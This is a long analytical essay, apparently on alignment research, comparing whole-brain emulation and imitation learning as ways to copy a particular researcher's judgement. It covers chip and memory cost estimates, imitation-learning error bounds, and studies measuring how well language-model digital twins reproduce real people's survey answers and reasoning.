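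A straightforward simulation would need many more chips. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human brain takes about 10¹⁹ calculations a second. The memo uses a slightly higher figure, which would take about 200,000 H100s. Reading every synapse 10,000 times a second raises that to between 400,000 and a million. But neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so the program can skip a synapse until a signal reaches it. The memo estimates that this would make the whole simulation 10 to 50 times faster, though nobody has published a test on anywhere near this many chips. Storing numbers less precisely would double the speed again.

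Memory then becomes the limit, because the chips have to hold the state of all 170 trillion synapses even while most are idle. With the variables needed for long-term learning, that state takes up at least 3 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing it all would take at least 37,500 chips and cost at least $75,000 an hour. The central figure of 20,000 chips therefore assumes that engineers can compress the state by deleting many of the weakest synapses.

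| Assumption about weak synapses | Data to hold | Chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep them all | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| delete a moderate share | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| delete most of them | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 |

Nobody has checked whether a detailed brain simulation still works after such deletions. Some of what distinguishes Brock from other researchers may lie in large numbers of weak synapses, in which case the cheaper emulation would also be a worse copy. Using chips with more memory would reduce the number needed without this risk.

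Speed is also limited, because the simulation advances in steps of 100 microseconds of simulated time, and all the chips have to finish one step before any can start the next. In a set of 20,000 chips, each handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs roughly 11 microseconds to calculate a step. At five times human speed, 20 microseconds are available for each step, which leaves some time for the chips to communicate. At ten times human speed, only 10 microseconds are available, which is too little even for the calculations.

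The boldest version of the proposal would run the emulation at a thousand times human speed. Each step would then have to finish in a tenth of a microsecond, and light travels only 30 metres in that time. More chips would shorten the calculations, and better programs might let chips exchange signals less often, but a thousandfold speed-up looks out of reach on hardware like this. At five times human speed, a year of computing would give Brock five years of thought.

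Existing simulations are much slower. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion very simple neurons on 14,000 chips, at 1/120 of real speed. Schons says they simulated about five minutes of brain activity, which would have taken about ten hours at that speed. They inferred the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, roughly a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

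### Emulations and AI systems on price

The memo puts a senior professional's pay at $200 an hour, so an hour of an emulation's thought would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a living person's. An AI system is cheaper than either. A 2,000-word document costs a few cents at the prices AI companies charge for their best models, while an emulation might spend several hours on it at $40,000 an hour. The few cents leave out the work an AI system may do before it writes its final answer, which is also paid for and can be a lot. A fairer comparison is with the Anthropic agents that spent 800 hours on an alignment problem for about $18,000, which would pay for 27 minutes of Brock's emulation.

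Running thousands of copies is even harder. The memo relies on a forecast that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. All of them together could run 2,000 emulations, and 1% of them could run 20. The chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, or about 200 if future models need 100 chips each.

Developers might be able to make a cheaper copy through distillation, which means training a smaller network to reproduce what the emulation does. One estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain's cognitive work is 10¹⁵ calculations a second, far less than the detailed simulation uses. The author thinks distillation could probably capture the next few seconds of a person's behaviour. To capture how the person's beliefs change over years, developers might first have to run the full emulation for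 years, and the result would be an imitation learner, with the problems of imitation.

A laboratory might still pay $40,000 an hour to run an emulation of Brock if a decision mattered enough and only her judgement would do. But while Brock herself is available, hiring her costs much less.

### Why emulation would probably come after AGI

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The memo's author expects it within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, so it would very likely come before any human emulation. AGI could then speed up emulation research, but the author estimates that emulation would still take about a year longer at the least, because much of the work is physical:

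- The update rules would take 3 to 12 months. Each batch of laboratory neurons needs one to three months to mature, and researchers would need at least two batches, one to derive the rules and one to check them.
- Tests on mice would take 2 to 4 months. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that found out afterwards that it had missed an important molecule could not go back.
- The human scan would take another 2 to 4 months, even with enormous numbers of microscopes.

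Each stage mostly has to wait for the one before. Schons thinks six months is possible if nearly everything works the first time and somebody spends around $10 billion on equipment, but that more than a year is more realistic. Checking whether Brock's emulation keeps her character may take longer still, since testing how it changes over a year takes a year at normal speed. Schons also doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much as it speeds up software, because chemistry limits the speed of many steps.

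### What an earlier arrival is worth

If AI keeps improving after AGI, much cheaper and more capable AI systems will already exist by the time emulations arrive. The author therefore thinks early spending on emulation could matter mainly during a moratorium, in which governments stop AI development and existing systems help build emulations. The memo includes a calculation of what that spending would buy.

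Suppose the moratorium has the same chance h of collapsing in each month, and that emulations take T months to build. Early spending brings them forward by Δ months. This helps only if the moratorium collapses in the gap between the new arrival date and the old one. When Δ is small, the probability of that is about:

V = hΔe^(−hT)

If h is very low, the moratorium would have lasted anyway. If h is very high, it collapses before emulations arrive on either schedule. V is largest when h = 1/T, which means that the moratorium lasts T months on average. Then:

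V = Δ/(eT)

The author guesses that $100 million spent before AGI would save 0.3 months out of 12. That gives 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%. Since h is unlikely to have exactly the best value, the author lowers this to 0.3%.

The author then gives a 10% chance that emulations are useful in principle, a 10% chance that politics allows a moratorium if they are useful, and a 10-percentage-point cut in the risk of catastrophe if they arrive in time. Multiplying the estimates together, $100 million would lower the risk by about 3 in a million. The formula is sound, but nearly all its inputs are guesses.

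### More money or a longer pause

Dalrymple said his plan might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. The dialogue mentions a figure of about $500 billion over 15 years. When asked what he would do first with $1 billion, he proposed separate teams to label membrane proteins, build a synchrotron beamline for brains, grow varied organoids, design microscope factories and finish the worm emulation. A project like this could show which obstacles are real before anyone spends money on 600,000 microscopes.

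The memo concedes that spending on the scale of today's AI investment would bring emulation forward, but expresses doubt that anyone will spend so much before AGI, or that a field this small could absorb even $1 billion quickly. Some of the work might also be useless later. For example, a map of a mouse brain helps little if it turns out to lack the right molecular data. *Digital people could make AI safer* partly answers this concern by suggesting that neuroscience might be useful long before anyone emulates a brain, for instance through better brain-computer interfaces.

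Much of the disagreement is about Δ. If a large programme cut the wait from 12 months to 6, the approximation above would no longer hold. The exact probability would be e^(−6h) − e^(−12h), which peaks at 25% as h varies. Someone who believes that money could save six months should therefore put a far higher value on early spending than the one in the memo, even with the same doubts about politics.

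If a stable pause lasted twenty years after AGI, a delay of one or two years would hardly matter, and emulations could arrive in time without early spending. But a government might impose the pause before AGI exists, to avoid building it. There would then be no AGI to speed up the neuroscience, and the wait would be closer to Schons's two decades or more. Saving two years out of twenty would be worth about 4% at best, and the pause would have to last far longer than the one year the memo assumes.

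## How does a program learn to imitate one person from behaviour?

For behavioural imitation, a company could use files it already has to train a program to predict what Brock does, without scanning Brock's brain. Problems arise later, when the program's own actions determine which situations it faces, and when a decision depends on reasons that Brock's record doesn't contain.

### The training objective

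In the procedure that *Just Imitate Humans?* proposes, each key press is an action, and everything a person sees or hears between key presses is an observation. Let s be the situation at a given moment, meaning everything that has happened so far, and let a be the action she takes next. A policy π gives each possible action a probability in each situation, written π(a | s). With n recordings of T steps each, the developer searches for the policy with the lowest log loss:

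L(π) = Σᵢ Σₜ log(1/π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ))

For each step t of every recording i, the developer finds the probability that the program gave to what Brock did and takes the logarithm of its inverse, then adds up the results. A step adds 0 if the probability was 1, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01.

The best policy under this measure gives each choice the same probability as Brock does. If she withholds 30% of findings of a certain kind, a program that gives withholding a probability of p has an average loss of −0.3 log p − 0.7 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.3.

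Developers train language models with the same objective, where s is the text so far and a is the next word or piece of a word. To make a digital twin, a developer can continue training an existing model on Brock's papers and email, which changes π, or put them in the model's input, which changes s. Measuring how closely the twin matches the person requires experiments on real people.

Log loss gives every keystroke equal weight. In the discussion below Cohen's post, a critic objected that an imitation learner would waste capacity on predicting a person's typical slips and the memories that an image happens to trigger, whereas an AI system with its own goal could model people only as closely as that goal required. Cohen replied that the imitation learner needs to predict people only in situations they will be in. That limits the range of situations, but predicting how Brock spells a name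 still counts as much as predicting a keystroke that determines whether she publishes.

### Why small errors can grow

During training, the program sees only situations from Brock's own work. Once it is in use, its choices lead it into situations unlike those, a problem called distribution shift. If it makes one odd choice on Monday, on Tuesday it faces a half-finished project that Brock would never have got into, and nothing in her record shows what to do with it.

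Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Suppose the program differs from the expert with probability ε in the situations that the expert reaches, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the program's expected total cost J(π) is limited by the expert's cost J(π*) and an extra term:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

The square arises because there are T chances to make a mistake and each mistake can spoil up to T steps. For a program that is wrong once in a thousand steps, on a task of a thousand steps:

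εT² = 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000

A program can't make more than 1,000 errors in a thousand steps, so the bound rules nothing out. If the number of errors grew only in proportion to T, the program would make about εT = 1 error.

The actual number of mistakes depends on the task. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a bad case in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last answer. After one mistake, every answer is wrong until another mistake cancels it. With the same ε and T, the paper's formula gives about 284 mistakes.

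Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Applied to Brock, it would work like this:

1. Brock works, and the developer trains a program on the record.
2. The program works, and the developer saves the situations it gets into.
3. Brock goes through those situations and says what she would do in each.
4. The developer adds her answers to the record, trains a new program on all of it, and returns to step 2.

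The record eventually covers the situations that the copy's own mistakes lead to. The extra loss is then at most about uεT, where ε is now the error rate in those situations and u is the most loss that one wrong step can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If Brock could repair any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong step can ruin everything, for example by publishing a dangerous finding, u can be as large as T, and the extra loss can again grow with the square of T.

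DAgger did better than earlier methods at a racing game and at Super Mario Bros. The expert in the Mario experiments was a planning program that could answer as often as needed. In theory, DAgger needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, and in each round Brock would have to understand projects full of choices she never made. She would also be saying what she would do, which may differ from what she does when the project is hers.

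### When the length of a task stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that log loss can avoid the square without any further questions to the expert. Their result needs three conditions:

- The expert's exact policy is among those that the program can represent.
- The program uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do, so a longer task doesn't give it more to learn.
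- The payoff for the whole task stays within a fixed range R, however many steps the task has.

For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the copy's payoff then falls short of the expert's by at most:

8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here |Π| is the number of policies the program can represent, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and n is the number of complete recordings. T no longer appears explicitly in the formula. If every step can earn its own payoff, R grows with T, but only linearly.

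The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. The probability that the program and the expert disagree at least once in a run is the same whichever of them is acting, so predicting the expert's runs well also limits the program's errors in its own runs. Under these conditions, longer recordings contain more examples of the same rule, and the error per step falls as T rises.

For Brock, n would be small, since she may have completed only thirty runs if each run is a research project. She also doesn't always make the same choice in the same situation. For an expert like this, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many recordings. If payoffs build up step by step, the number of recordings needed can again grow with T², unless each choice matters little on its own.

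Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, and longer tasks did not make the copies worse. In a task where the program had to close brackets in the right order, longer sequences did make them worse, because the expert had to be more complex. I suspect research is more like the bracket task, since a longer project gives Brock more to keep track of. The experiments also met the first condition automatically by giving the copy the same type of neural network as the expert, which nobody can do when the expert is human.

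In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied programs that can't represent the expert exactly. They measured error as a squared distance between the probabilities that the copy and the expert give to whole sequences. If the best available program has an error of ε², training with log loss may select one whose error is around ε²T, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps in the sequence. They proved that any objective that adds up a loss step by step has this weakness in the worst case. Another method avoids it but requires an impractical amount of computation.

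A larger network wouldn't necessarily solve this, because the mismatch can also come from missing information. If Brock dropped a project because of a colleague's unrecorded remark, no policy based on the record can reliably reproduce her decision.

### The same choices for different reasons

In 2019 Pim de Haan and colleagues described a related failure, which they called causal confusion. A program might learn to drive from videos that show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking lasts many frames, so the light is on in nearly all the frames where the driver is braking, and the program can predict her well by braking whenever it sees the light. When the program itself drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it keeps driving towards a pedestrian. It would drive better with the dashboard hidden, even though it would have less information.

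Brock's notes could contain a cue like that light. Suppose she usually writes "something's off" shortly before she rejects a result. A copy could learn to write the phrase about as often as she does and to reject results after it, so its notes would read like hers even if it hadn't learned what makes her suspicious. DAgger could expose the mistake if the copy accepted a bad result during training and Brock said she would have rejected it, but someone has to give the copy bad results that it would wrongly accept.

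As with Brock's emails about the off switch, a record may not show what the person was trying to achieve, even if the copy relies on the right cues. On Filan's podcast AXRP (2020), the researcher Rohin Shah described human behaviour as the output of a "planning module", which takes a goal and a picture of the world and produces a policy. Different combinations of goal and planning can produce the same policy. If Brock spends two extra days checking a result and misses a deadline, she may care more about being right than about being on time, or she may be bad at estimating how long checks take. An imitation learner needs only the policy, so it doesn't have to distinguish between these explanations. But suppose the copy later gets a tool that accurately predicts how long each check will take. With that tool, Brock would still do the check and miss the deadline if she cares most about being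 right, but she would skip it if she is just bad at estimating. The developer can't work out which of these the copy should do from more recordings made before the tool existed.

### A copy that asks when it is unsure

If several explanations fit the record but disagree about what Brock would do now, the copy could ask her. Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda designed an imitator that does this as it runs. It keeps a set of candidate policies that fit her behaviour so far, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the chance that it hands the decision to her.

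Suppose two candidates remain. One assigns a probability of 0.9 to publishing a finding and 0.1 to withholding it, and the other assigns 0.2 and 0.8. The imitator publishes with probability 0.2, withholds with probability 0.1, and asks Brock with probability 0.7. If both candidates had assigned 0.9 and 0.1, the imitator would never ask.

The guarantee covers work that never restarts, where an early mistake can change everything afterwards. The imitator starts with no information about Brock, but if an event would have been very unlikely with her making every decision, the theorem limits how likely it can be with the imitator. Nobody has to list the dangerous events beforehand for this limit to apply. The imitator also relies on her less often over time.

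In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen mentions an alternative, in which the imitator asks whenever it expects to learn enough from the answer. The expected information gain is an average, over all candidates, of how far each one's probabilities are from the blend of all of them. Each candidate counts according to its current weight. If Brock's true policy has weight w and the total is below a threshold ε, then her own term is below ε too:

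w × D(Brock, blend) < ε, so D(Brock, blend) < ε/w

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. With ε = 0.001 and w = 0.1, the imitator acts alone only where D is below 0.01. If earlier evidence has misled the imitator and w is one in a million, the limit is 1,000, which gives no protection.

Both designs assume that Brock's true policy is among the candidates, which is also the first condition in Foster and colleagues' analysis. No computer can track every policy she might have, so a real system would have to approximate, and its candidates might all make the same wrong prediction. The method also needs Brock to be available. For a copy running at a thousand times human speed, waiting an hour for her answer would be equivalent to waiting about six weeks.

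### A lifetime of writing against a brain

If Brock writes 2,000 words a day for 50 years, she produces 36.5 million words, or about 220 megabytes. By the estimate in djbinder's memo, the state of her emulation would take up at least 3 petabytes, about 14 million times as much.

This ratio probably overstates what an imitation learner lacks. Much of a brain's state has to do with seeing, walking and breathing, and much of the rest could vary without changing any decision. A digital twin also starts from a language model that already contains English, mathematics and most of what Brock shares with other researchers. Her record only has to supply how she differs from them, and a few megabytes might describe many of those differences.

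But size doesn't measure relevance either. A thousand more emails about meeting times would add almost nothing about her judgement.

### Deduction from structure or induction from behaviour

In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, one participant asked about the shortcut of training a very large network to predict brain activity, the way language models predict text. In reply, three people who know the field explained why they would trust an emulation more.

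Dalrymple thought training a network on brain activity was a little better than training it to imitate words, because brain activity reveals more about the process that produces the words. But the network would still have to generalise from examples. He argued that a scan provides data about the physical causes of the brain's processing, so its users could deduce what the brain would do from its mechanism instead of generalising from past examples. The habits of generalisation built into a learning program would then have no influence on the result.

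I think this is right about the goal but too strong about the method. His own plan includes a machine-learning team to work out how a scanned structure determines the equations for its activity, which is also induction. But induction about cells has more data to draw on. A brain has billions of neurons, so researchers can check a rule about one type of synapse on thousands of examples, whereas they have only two examples of Brock withholding a finding. A correct rule about synapses also applies when she faces a decision unlike any she has made before.

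Lisa Thiergart, who then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought a network the size of GPT-4 or its successor might be big enough, but that good recordings from living brains would be in short supply. She worried that training could produce a system whose inputs and outputs look human but which works differently inside and behaves unpredictably in new situations. This could happen without the system intending to deceive anyone. With a faithful emulation, people could at least use the behaviour of billions of living humans as a guide.

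Sandberg similarly argued that when human minds go wrong, they mostly do so in ways that people recognise. He was concerned with whether a copy would be human-like or only "humanish", behaving similarly but working differently. He thought an emulation's structure makes it more likely to be human-like, and he would test this by checking whether its responses have the same causes as in the living brain. He also guessed that the simplest way to fake a great many features of something is to be that thing. If so, a sufficiently demanding imitation might end up working like Brock, though Sandberg expected that researchers would first need more practice at telling when language models are faking.

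### Training on recordings of the brain

Some researchers have proposed using brain data without building an emulation. At the time of the dialogue, Thiergart and Dalrymple were seeking money to test whether such data could help a language model predict text better and match human preferences more closely.

Cole Wyeth proposes a more detailed scheme in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*. It starts from Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that predicting a person is harder than simulating her. A program can produce a sentence that Brock might write by simulating her once. But to calculate the probability of a given sentence, it has to consider all the states of mind that fit what she has written so far, and how many of them lead to that sentence. Training with log loss requires these probabilities, so it may produce something more capable than Brock that works quite differently, perhaps with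 an inner optimiser. However, Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject the published arguments that this would threaten humanity.

Wyeth notes that the difference disappears if the person's next action is fully determined by what the program can see. He would therefore give the program detailed recordings of the person's brain. If the recordings were current, though, the program could predict a key press just by detecting that Brock had decided to make it. So the developer would gradually increase the delay in the recordings during training. The delay might start at a tenth of a second, then grow to a minute and finally a day. To predict Brock's actions from older recordings and more recent events, the program would have to learn how her thoughts develop. With a day's delay, it would also have to learn how a day's experience changes her.

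The scheme needs far better recordings than anyone can make today. Wyeth thinks the biggest obstacle is the outside world's influence on Brock. If her next action depends on an email that the program can't see, the program has to predict the email, and so has to model whoever is writing it. Training would have to happen where the program receives everything that reaches her.

He also insists that developers start with an untrained network rather than a large language model, so that if the precautions fail, the result probably won't begin much more capable than the person. This makes 220 megabytes of writing look even less likely to be enough, because the network would also have to learn English and mathematics from Brock.

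## How closely do today's models reproduce particular people?

Wyeth's scheme starts from an untrained network, but the digital twins researchers have tested so far start from a large language model. Most imitate survey volunteers, because a researcher can put the same question to a volunteer and her twin and compare the answers.

### Interviews with a thousand Americans

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They also took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything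 except the interview.

The researchers made each twin by putting the transcript of a person's interview into a language model's prompt. Their earlier analysis used GPT-4o. The latest version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5 and adds twins that also have the person's survey answers, except the one being predicted.

People don't always answer the same question in the same way. On the 150 survey questions that the researchers scored, participants repeated their own answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time. When a twin misses an answer, the person may simply have been wavering. The first version of the paper therefore divided each twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. Suppose Brock answers 100 questions, and two weeks later she repeats 80 of her answers. If her twin matches 68 of the original answers, its normalised accuracy is:

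68 ÷ 80 = 0.85

The first version reported 85% for twins made from interviews. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this was a ratio of the same kind, so the twins matched fewer than 85% of people's answers. The latest version gives the raw figures next to the retest figures. The third column here is the raw average divided by the retest average. The last column shows how much of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching the person's own consistency each method closes.

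| What the prediction uses | Answers matched | Divided by 79.5% | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| the most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| the person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

Someone who knows nothing about Brock can score 0.75 by always giving the most common answer, so a normalised accuracy of 0.87 is less impressive than it sounds. The last column is a fairer measure of how much the interview adds. It shows that a two-hour interview gets a twin about halfway from that baseline to a perfect score, which is still a substantial gain over using demographic facts.

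A person's own consistency isn't a true upper limit either. Suppose Brock answers yes to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. She gives the same answer twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A twin that always says yes matches her 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.80 ÷ 0.68 = 1.18. A twin that scores 1 is therefore not necessarily as close to Brock as possible.

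The interviews also helped the twins reproduce people's personality scores. The correlation between the twins' scores and the people's, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was 0.73 when the twins were given demographic facts and 0.86 when they were given both interviews and surveys. When the people retook the test, their two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.95.

The twins' predictions were worse for the economic games. In one of them, a participant decides how much of a sum of money to give to someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for twins given demographic facts and 0.29 for twins given interviews and surveys, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The correlation with individuals' choices was 0.56 with demographic facts and no higher than 0.50 for any of the twins that had interviews or surveys. Yet participants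 made consistent choices when retested, with a correlation of 0.90, so there was something stable for a twin to capture. Park and colleagues suggest that people may describe their values in an interview without revealing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. The game results are the most worrying in the paper for anyone who hopes to copy a person's values from what she says about them.

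Further tests show what the twins use from an interview. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the twins still matched 67.1% of the survey answers. When they replaced the transcripts with bullet points, which removed the person's way of speaking, the twins matched 68.7%. The interview contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. If a participant mentions being a full-time student, for example, the model doesn't need to think like her to infer that she probably has no supervisor at work.

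Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but revised the paper afterwards.

### How a twin can score well and capture little of the person

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. The team, from Columbia University and elsewhere, made a twin of each volunteer by giving GPT-4.1 the volunteer's earlier answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. They then invited the volunteers to 19 new studies, on subjects from politics and privacy to luxury goods, and had the twins answer the same questions. The studies had 1,784 participants and 164 outcomes, all registered in advance.

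The team calculated accuracy for each outcome by taking the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, dividing it by the length of the scale and subtracting the result from 1. If Brock answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. They also calculated the correlation across people, which shows whether people who give high answers have twins that also give high answers.

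| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| all of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The model's accuracy was about 0.75 whether or not the team told it anything about the person. The difference between the two results, 0.748 and 0.746, could easily be chance (p = 0.37).

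For example, suppose seven people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and each gives a different answer. A program that predicts 4 for everyone is wrong by 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 points, or 1.71 on average. Its accuracy is 1 − 1.71/6 = 0.71, although it can't tell any of the seven apart. Real answers usually cluster more than this, so making the same prediction for everyone scores even higher.

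A twin can also capture differences between people without becoming more accurate. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with the same demographic profile who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins made from demographic facts might both answer 3, while twins made from everything known about the two people might answer 3 and 5. Each prediction is still one point off, but the second pair of twins puts the people in the right order. On the real question, using the full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

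The full data raised the average correlation across all outcomes to 0.197, about as strong as the correlation between height and intelligence. A correlation of this size accounts for around 4% of the variation in participants' answers.

The data may be partly to blame. The team also trained an ordinary statistical model on the same 500 answers, plus other participants' answers to the new question. Even with data from 650 participants, its correlation stayed below 0.29. It needed about 180 participants to match the twins, which were given no one's answers to the new question. So the language model made decent use of the answers it had, but 500 survey answers may reveal little about what a person will say in an unfamiliar study. Switching to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or other models didn't help much, and the best correlation from any set-up was 0.232.

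### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also looked for patterns in the errors and found five:

- The twins differed too little from one another. Their answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, they were on average 0.175 from what the model answered with no personal information, and 0.252 from what the person answered.
- They relied on stereotypes. Their answers were only 0.132 from those of twins made from demographic facts alone.
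- They were more accurate for some groups, especially people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- Their opinions leaned in particular directions. They were more trusting of other people than their originals were, and also friendlier to technology. For example, they were more willing to accept hiring by algorithm and found targeted advertising less intrusive.
- They were too rational and knew too much. On questions with a correct answer, they tended to give it whether or not the person had.

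A bias towards trusting technology would be a particular problem in a copy of Brock, whose job is to be suspicious of AI systems. People checking the copy's work might not notice the bias, because the copy would still write about safety in her style.

Park and colleagues have since repeated two of these tests and got the opposite results with their best twins, which used interviews and surveys. These twins' answers matched the person's 73% of the time, and matched the answers the model gave for nobody in particular 64% of the time. When the model had only demographic facts, the figures were 61% and 75%. The best twins were also closer to the person than to a demographic stereotype, by 3.6 percentage points. However, they were still too rational in the economic games, and they exaggerated the effects in the psychology experiments by a median factor of 4.9.

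It isn't clear why the two teams disagree. Park and colleagues used a newer model and had interviews as well as surveys. Their questions also covered religion, work, family and confidence in institutions, which people often discuss when interviewed about their lives. Peng and colleagues tried newer models too, so the model alone is less likely to explain the difference. It seems more likely that the questions matter a great deal, and that a person's settled views are easier to predict than her reaction to something new.

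### Familiar questions and new ones

A German study fits this explanation. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) made twins of 500 participants in a panel survey on subjects such as jobs, families and household equipment. The 2023 round alone has more than 900 answers from each participant. The researchers held back 183 questions and tested three openly available models in 60 combinations of model and method. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation was 0.590, three times the average correlation that Peng and colleagues found.

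But the questions they held back came from the same survey as the rest, and someone's answers about her job and household make her other answers on those subjects much easier to predict. A company that wants to copy Brock would need to know how well her record predicts decisions of a kind she has never faced.

The German twins did better with a plain list of the person's past answers than with a written description of the person. Adding more information continued to help, but with diminishing returns. Having the model reason before answering improved its ranking of people but not its accuracy.

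In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested twins of the volunteers with 500 answers on 17 tasks from decision-making research. Overall accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, depending on the model. For single questions, the correlation across people was mostly below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks it was no higher than random answers might produce.

They also calculated the correlation across the questions that one person answered, which was much higher. If nearly everyone in a survey rates honesty highly and fame poorly, Brock's twin can do the same, and its answers will correlate with hers even if it has no information about her in particular. Peng and colleagues note that the high correlation in the first version of Park's paper was of this kind. A developer who wants Brock's judgement rather than that of people in general needs the correlation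 across people.

Zhang and Ma also tested whether the twins made 16 kinds of mistake that the volunteers had made. The six models reproduced between 5 and 11 of them. One is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards an irrelevant number they have just seen. When asked how many countries there are in Africa, the twins ignored the number and often gave the correct answer, 54. With one model they did so 99.95% of the time.

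One of these effects comes close to a moral judgement. In a scenario about a vaccine, about 45% of people typically refuse it, apparently because they think causing harm is worse than allowing it. For five of the models, between 0.2% and 9.4% of twins refused. If Brock would refuse the vaccine and her twin accepts it, the twin has replaced her moral view with another one, even if some philosophers would say that the twin chose better. This difference would hardly change the twin's average accuracy over many questions.

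In another test, researchers gave the digital twins different dates and news from the COVID-19 pandemic. The models mostly identified the dates and events, but their accuracy barely changed, staying within half a percentage point for three models. Real people's attitudes shifted during those months, and a twin with information about the events doesn't necessarily change its answers as the person did.

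### Imitating a philosopher

Answers on a scale give little evidence of how a person argues. In an early test of imitating a thinker, Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Then 425 people tried to pick his answer from the five. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) reports that 25 experts on his work succeeded 51% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and people with no background in philosophy scored close to chance.

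The experts picked Dennett's answer 51% of the time. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise it, they recognised it about 39% of the time. On two of the ten questions, they chose one of the model's answers more often than his. These results were impressive for GPT-3, which is now several generations old.

But the experts were judging whether an answer sounded like Dennett. They could prefer a fluent paragraph in his style that defended a view he would have rejected, and the scoring would not penalise it. Dennett had also published for decades on questions like these, so the test doesn't show how the model would have handled an objection he had never considered, which is when a colleague would most want his opinion.

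More recent tests check whether a program can pass for a particular person in conversation. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a player exchanges messages with two people whose names are hidden. One is a friend of the player, and the other pretends to be that friend. They discuss a problem such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and after at most ten minutes the player guesses which one is the friend.

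The researchers then built a program to impersonate the paper's lead author. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, his personality test, a 2,400-word autobiography and an archive of 434,085 messages from ten years of conversations. Players took the program for the author in 7 of 10 rounds against a friend who was also impersonating him. In rounds against the author himself, they picked the real one in 13 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance, and with so few rounds only a very large effect would be detectable.

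The game is also easier for an impersonator than it sounds. When ten groups of three friends played it without any program, they identified the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, hardly better than tossing a coin. Players said they relied on cues such as word choice, typing habits and how outgoing someone seemed, and rarely mentioned values or preferences. A program could therefore pass without reproducing any of the values of the person it imitates.

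Wellyanto and colleagues describe a related test, in which people rank possible replies by how likely they are to come from a particular person. Current methods did far better at convincing strangers than at convincing the person's acquaintances. Training a model further on someone's messages captured the style of everyday chat better, while looking up relevant old messages worked better for opinions and preferences. A developer who judged a copy of Brock by how much it sounded like her might therefore choose further training, even if looking up her old messages would reproduce her opinions better.

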